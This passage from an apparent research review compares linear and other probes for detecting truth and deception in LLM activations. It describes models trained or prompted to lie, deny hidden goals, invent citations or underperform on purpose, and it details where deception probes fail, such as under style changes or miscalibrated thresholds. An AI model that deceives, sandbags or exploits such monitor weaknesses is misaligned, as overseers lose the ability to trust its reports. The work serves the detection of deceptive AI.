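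In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 9%. Between layers 4 and 10, a logistic probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated versions almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0, as the formula predicts. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about 33% each. A few layers later $t_G$ dominated, and the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement. The plane seems to be a stage in the model's processing, and researchers who study only one layer can mistake it for the final form.

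Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether finding truth requires an elaborate probe. They trained four probes (logistic regression, a support vector machine, the mean difference and a perceptron) on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on every topic. They succeeded on four topics in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the differences between the probes were negligible. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann attributed to the probes lies in the models.

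They are probably right that a more complex probe would not have changed the result, but their choice of layer may have changed it. They picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. The same probes might have worked on more topics a few layers later. Their standard for success, any AUROC above 0.5, is also low. A control with random model weights is more reassuring. On statements about animals, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so none of them had produced the truth direction by itself.

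### Instructions and counting

The prompt can affect whether a model appears to have one truth direction or several. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". The truth directions from the two prompts had low cosine similarity. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities when the statements were bare, but almost perfectly to simple facts when the question was added. So two researchers using the same model and the same logistic probe could disagree about whether arithmetic and geography share a truth direction because they used different prompts.

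Adding the question didn't help with counting. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" was true of a list of two cities, but its AUROC fell to about 0.75 once the list had three or more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for statements that a model can judge by recall. Another probe could overturn this conclusion more easily than the others about truth directions discussed here, because the study used only logistic regression, with 1,400 training statements for 4,096 dimensions. A larger training set might raise the score, and a perceptron might find a non-linear code. The model may also be unable to count the cities, in which case there is no knowledge to find. Comparing the probe with the model's own answers would help distinguish these explanations.

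### A small model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared a model's answers with a probe of its activations on logical reasoning. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. It did in half of the 1,200 cases, and in the other half one edit had made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. A logistic probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

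Taken alone, these two numbers suggest that the model conceals what it knows. The controls lead to a more ordinary explanation.

| Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 |
| A separate text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Probe, with the premises removed | 0.817 |
| Probe, with premises from another problem | 0.828 |
| The model's output score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" | 0.887 |
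| Probe, with the correct premises | 0.964 |

The difference between the two output scores is a linear probe on the final activation, with its threshold at zero. It ranked the conclusions well, but every score was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. LDA had the same fault in the distant-cluster example. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it centered the scores near the original threshold and mostly preserved their order.

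The middle-layer probe therefore improved on the output's AUROC by 0.076. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the gain was only 0.010 and 0.008. The rows with missing or mismatched premises show that some of the probe's success had nothing to do with logic, because an altered conclusion often sounds less plausible by itself. But when conclusions were altered by swapping who did what to whom, which leaves the words unchanged, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so there it did rely on whether the conclusion followed.

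Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. When the model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", the 4-billion-parameter version's output scores had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means they ranked the conclusions in almost perfectly reversed order.

Villuri and colleagues also tested the small model on a maze task, where it had to follow an ant's moves across a grid and check a stated final position. The model again always answered "YES". With two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the output 0.587. With four to six moves, the scores were 0.581 and 0.538, and they concluded that there was almost nothing to find. A multilayer perceptron might conceivably have scored higher. Checking whether two positions match is non-linear, much like exclusive or, and the model might have worked out where the ant ended up without comparing that with the stated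 position. If a perceptron then succeeded, the activations would contain the ant's position, but the probe, rather than the model, might have done the comparison. A linear probe trained to predict the final coordinates would better test whether the model had worked out the ant's position.

When a model writes its own conclusions, the comparison is harder to control. Villuri and colleagues found that a classifier given ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted the correctness of the 4-billion-parameter model's conclusions with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe on the activations. Small models often fail by writing fragments, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting fragments, which is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

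### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty

A probe's prediction that a model will fail may also reflect how hard the question is for every model. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to supply the word for a definition, in English and Chinese. The models often failed to produce words they could recognise in a list. A logistic probe on the activations predicted these failures better than chance before the model had written anything, while the models' stated confidence predicted them no better than chance.

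A classifier that used only four features of an item's difficulty beat every Chinese probe. For each model, the average failure rate of the other five models on the same item also predicted failure better than any of the probes, even though those rates contain no information from inside the model under test. The probes may therefore be picking up an item's difficulty rather than a sense, which the model can't put into words, of whether it knows the word. Xia and colleagues treat the probe as a useful warning signal, but not as evidence that the model has access to its own state.

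A more flexible probe might have scored higher only because it measured difficulty more accurately, which would not change this interpretation. The model could still have self-knowledge even though the probe predicted its errors less well than the other models' failure rate did, because a predictor that is weaker overall can still contain information that the failure rate lacks. The informative test is whether the probe predicts which words a particular model will miss among words that the other models miss equally often.

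## Probe choice in tests for deception

Researchers in this field usually count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so they can't label an example from a wrong answer alone. They usually get around this by instructing a model to lie about facts it clearly knows and training a probe on the activations, hoping that the probe also works on lies that arise in other ways.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

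In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) combined simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a logistic probe on Llama-3.3-70B to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who built on the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the statement is the same under both instructions and that the training data leave out its last five tokens. The probe therefore learns from fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which don't yet show whether the claim is true.

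Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe in more realistic settings, such as a trading agent that hides its use of an insider tip and a model that deliberately fails a safety test. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own work, describes tests that varied a probe's training data and the tokens it read. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios separated deceptive responses from honest ones but not from ordinary chat. Another probe read the activations after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", and the answer "No". It separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

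The main probe sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception but fired much less on chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception. If so, a threshold set on ordinary chat won't keep false alarms at 1% in conversations where deception is a theme.

### Calibrating the threshold

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the high detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across ordinary responses. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across those responses. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

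The direction of the error is surprising, because single tokens vary more than averages do, so pooling them should normally set the threshold too high. A few short responses with high scores could have the opposite effect. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each and score low throughout, while the other three have 10 tokens each and score high throughout. The short responses supply only 0.15% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens falls among the low scores. All three short responses then trigger the alarm, which makes the false-positive rate at least 3%.

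The correction leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged but raises the estimated share of role-playing lies it misses from one in 25 to about one in four, which matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy it. Cooney and colleagues note that the original paper had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could alter the detection rate considerably.

### Seven probes and four kinds of lie

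To find out how much the probe family matters, one has to hold the lies fixed and change the probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* does this for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the tested models produced themselves:

- In harm-pressure choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly.
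- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing the answer to such a question.
- In the convincing game, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, researchers have fine-tuned the model to know the user's gender and deny knowing it.

The training data included fabricated claims from a separate dataset, DolusChat. Five of the probes read the model's response: logistic regression, the mean difference, a probe confined to the truth-and-polarity plane, a low-rank quadratic probe, and a null-space probe that repeatedly fits a direction, removes it and fits another. The other two are logistic probes that read the last token after the follow-up question about deception. One uses the same training source as the first five, and the other trains on half of each test dataset and predicts labels for the remaining half.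 The table gives the AUROC at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

| Probe | Harm-pressure choice | Harm-pressure knowledge report | Convincing game | Gender secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.56 |
| Mean difference | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.61 |
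| Null-space | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| Follow-up | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.29 |
| Follow-up, trained within the dataset | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

No probe family is best on every dataset. Excluding the probe trained within each dataset, logistic regression is best on the convincing game, the quadratic and truth-and-polarity probes each lead on gender secret at one depth, and the follow-up probe leads on harm-pressure choice at the deeper layer. The kind of lie affects the results much more than the probe family does. At the earlier layer, the five probes that read the response never differ by more than 0.14 on any one dataset, while logistic regression alone ranges from 0.14 to 0.76 across the four datasets.

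The layer can also matter more than the probe family. On harm-pressure choice, moving the logistic probe deeper lowers its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.31, turning a weak detector into one that tends to rank honest answers above lies. The family does matter in one case, the convincing game at the deeper layer, where the mean difference scores 0.44 and logistic regression scores 0.84. A researcher who tried only the mean difference there would have missed a usable signal.

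### Reversed transfer

The scores on the knowledge-report dataset are too low to come from uninformative probes. With 100 lies and 100 honest answers, an uninformative probe's AUROC would average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04, so a score of 0.13 is almost impossible by chance. Multiplying the probe's output by $-1$ turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so the same weights with the opposite sign would score 0.87. The probe's direction therefore carries information about these lies, but its sign is reversed from training. Knowing to flip the sign would require labels from the new dataset, and flipping it on every dataset would turn the logistic probe's 0.84 on the convincing game into 0.16.

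The ordinary follow-up probe is a better comparison for the probe trained within the dataset than the one that scores 0.13, which reads different tokens. Both are logistic probes on the last token after the follow-up question. The ordinary follow-up probe has an AUROC of 0.12 at the deeper layer, and changing only the training examples raises that to 0.95.

According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the reversal occurs because the model's representation of direct fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies hazardous knowledge. The wording of the answers offers a simpler explanation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored denials as less deceptive than other replies,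 and picked up nothing else, would get 0.084. Training on fabricated claims could easily teach a probe to score confident assertions higher than professions of ignorance. The wording could also explain much of the 0.95, so that figure doesn't show that the model represents its denials as lies.

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies on Llama. They tested directions that run from the average activation of honest personas to that of deceptive ones. At the middle layer, none of these separated the lies from the honest replies any better than random directions might. They built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same scripted denial after each. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four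 models, and narrowly on a third. Both kinds of direction are differences between averages, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

The reversal also varies with the model and the layer. In Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression scored 0.35 on the knowledge-report dataset. The quadratic probe avoided the reversal but scored 0.54, which is close to chance. On Llama, the benchmark's own linear probe scored 0.12 at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at the middle layer, and it ranked the lies well but detected none of them at the standard threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary responses.

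In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced a reversal under controlled conditions. A system prompt tells the model a secret bit, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit equals the prescribed answer in every example, so the labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe with AUROC $a$ for the true bit has AUROC $1-a$ for the prescribed answer.

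A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the true bit at the final layer of a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival. A logistic probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. The comparison still shows that a score near zero doesn't mean the model has erased or hidden the truth.

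Retraining a probe for every condition causes a related problem. Jayabahu varied the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B while keeping its weights fixed. For one prompt, a probe retrained on that prompt's ally conversations scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained once on a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies. A researcher who retrained the probe each time could have concluded that the prompt had inverted the model's representation of the truth.

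### Two verdicts on hidden goals

In all the cases so far except gender secret and the reward-trained version of Jayabahu's game, the model lies because of an instruction or pressure in its prompt. Auditors worry more about a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and denies having it. Two papers from 2026 tested probes on such models, and their results seem to conflict on whether the probes work.

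Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models based on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI-safety questions or assuming that the user is a woman. The models deny the behaviour when asked but state it in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that they know about it.

Cooney and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and a new one called Did-You-Lie. The new probe uses the activation at the yes-or-no answer to a question about whether the model lied in its last message. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.52 for the rebuilt probe and 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. The two probes had reached 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies told by the corresponding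 base models. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reused seven of these models and added an eighth, which secretly promotes a cloud-computing company. Their axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across six layers of the model. Its median AUROC was 0.91 with a follow-up question, and 0.94 without one in a closer comparison with Cooney and colleagues. The set-ups differ in many respects:

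| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe, with follow-up | Axial probe, without follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Models | 13, on two base models | 8, on Qwen3.6-27B | 7, on Qwen3.6-27B |
| Training data | The model's own true and false answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly by other models | Same as with follow-up |
| Activations | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens of the follow-up exchange | Six layers, all tokens of the final exchange |
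| Added question | "Did you lie?" | "Did you respond truthfully?" | None |
| Honest answers | Replies to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | True denials of other hidden goals | True denials of other hidden goals |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the metric. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and Cooney and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow Gaussian curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold but only 0.54 at a false-positive rate of 1%. For an AUROC of 0.91, the figures are 0.83 and 0.66. The real results fit this pattern. At false-positive rates of at most 2%, the axial probe detected a median of 40% of the lies, which makes its balanced accuracy about 0.69. That is close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65,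 even though Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the tested model's own honest answers, which is easier than reusing a threshold set on ordinary chat.

The AUROCs still differ by 0.16 to 0.19. To see how much of this difference comes from the probe's architecture, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained three other probes on the same data. The linear and perceptron probes read the last token at each of six layers and average the results. The covariance probe uses the mean and covariance of activations across tokens. All of them use the follow-up question, and each score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the answers "Yes" and "No". The last column below uses only the probabilities the model assigns to those two answers, without a probe.

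| Hidden behaviour | Linear | Perceptron | Covariance | Axial | Model's answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
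| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The medians for the linear and axial probes differ by only 0.02 when the training data and the question are held fixed, even though the linear probe has about 31,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million. The differences are larger for individual models, but they don't consistently favour either architecture. The linear probe is 0.09 better than the axial probe when the hidden belief is that the user is female, and 0.07 worse when it is that the user is male.

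Without the follow-up question, architecture seems to matter more. Single-layer linear probes trained on the large dataset had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, compared with 0.94 for the axial probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore attribute between 0.09 and 0.21 of the gap with the Did-You-Lie probe to architecture. However, the probes differ in how many tokens and layers they read as well as in the kind of function they compute. The transcript in this version includes the model's reasoning, so the axial probe may have read the activations at the words that reveal the model's goal, while a linear probe on the last token can use only the earlier information still present there. The follow-up version leaves out the reasoning and covers only a short exchange, which could explain why the axial probe's advantage nearly vanishes there.

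The large training set may have helped less than its size suggests. A linear probe trained on it scored 0.74 at the worst of the four layers, about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe, which was trained on answers about cities. The linear probe scored 0.86 at the best layer, but Hollinsworth and colleagues identified that layer from the test results. The gap between the two probes is therefore at most 0.11. Differences in the training data, the base models, the wording of the question and the choice of honest answers could all contribute to it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated their effects.

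The base model could matter. In tests that made gender relevant without asking about it, the gender models built on Qwen3.6 acted on their hidden belief 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on Qwen3.5. How the papers filtered lies probably explains little, because both kept only lies whose reasoning reveals the hidden goal. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also dropped honest denials that their reasoning monitor flagged, which may have removed some difficult cases. Using existing or new questions made almost no difference, with medians of 0.93 and 0.95 respectively.

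The model's own answer probabilities did as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median of 39% of lies caught at the same strict threshold. As in the logical-reasoning test, using these probabilities amounts to using a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own training, so this performance required neither a complex probe nor a labelled set of lies. The two methods differed widely on some models, though. The answer probabilities caught 43% of the self-promoting model's lies and the axial probe 17%, while for the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, the answer probabilities caught 7% and the axial probe 42%. The two methods seem to miss different lies, so combining them might help.

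All four probes failed on the model that deliberately underperforms at maths. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of its underperformance earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until something in the conversation brings it up. That is plausible, but the example also makes the task easier, because the model's denial now contradicts an answer visible in the conversation. Most of the probe's training data consists of falsehoods of this kind.

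Architecture made a clearer difference on held-out examples from the training sources. With activations from the largest Qwen model, the axial and covariance probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, while single-layer perceptrons averaged 0.956 and single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. When an agent pursued a secret side task, the four architectures were within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and covariance probes scored 0.98, the perceptron 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89. A probe that spans tokens and layers is therefore a reasonable default if enough varied training data are available, but its advantage on familiar data may not carry over to a new kind of lie.

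### Prompts, styles and subspaces

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much several other choices matter. They trained 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Gemma-2-9B, the layer explained 2.7%, the factual statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%.

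These percentages don't show how much probe family matters compared with the other factors, because all 2,000 probes were logistic regressions. They also depend on how widely each factor varied. The Gemma experiment used only three layers but a much more varied set of instructions, with prompts about bluffing, forgery, white lies and other kinds of deception. With a wider range of layers, layer choice could have accounted for a larger share, as the drop from 0.64 to 0.31 in the seven-probe comparison suggests.

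The same paper gives a more direct reason to doubt that a linear boundary is the main limitation. Logistic probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. The probe trained on the standard instruction pair averaged 0.689. On a dataset where the model is pressured to misstate facts it knows, that probe scored 0.374, and training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697. A linear probe can separate the examples within almost every dataset, but training on the wrong contrast gives it the wrong weights. Some of the near-perfect scores may rest on shortcuts such as the wording of denials.

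Cooney and colleagues also compared two probes, choosing the family for each from the same three options (mean difference, logistic regression and a two-layer perceptron) by testing on prompted lies. They then prompted an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.68, and the Did-You-Lie probe had 0.90 to 0.93. The training examples and the added question probably account for most of this gap. Small changes to the question mattered less. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.82 when the question asked about lying, and 0.79 for both honesty and truthfulness.

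Changes in writing style can also make a probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Linear probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data, so the architecture had not caused the failure. Varied examples presumably help for the same reason that balancing affirmative and negated statements helps a truth probe.

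Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. One direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. A single direction can still separate the classes in some cases, since every linear probe scores examples along one direction and these probes were nearly perfect on clean data. The signal is probably spread over many weak features, so a single direction chosen to represent deception in general captures only some of them. A linear probe can add up weak features as well as any other probe, provided the training data show which ones stay reliable.

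More varied training data doesn't always improve a probe. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the standard training data with the more varied sets from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen3.5-27B. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option on any dataset. The added examples have to vary in whatever will change when the probe is in use, which is hard to know in advance.

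Restricting the probe can sometimes substitute for better data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* studies linear probes confined to a few principal components of the training activations in Llama-3.1-8B. With the right components, a probe trained on one kind of deception did nearly as well on others as probes trained directly on them. The restriction changes the probe family but keeps the boundary flat, so the result suggests that removing unhelpful directions can matter more than allowing a curved boundary. Choosing the components is difficult. When a language model chose them by reading the examples that activated each one most and least, the probe closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable score on insider trading but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

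Comparisons that vary only the probe family are still rare. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on role-play, but all eight are linear, so it mainly compares training data. A detector that ranks well also isn't guaranteed to be useful as an alarm. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors, setting the threshold for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.
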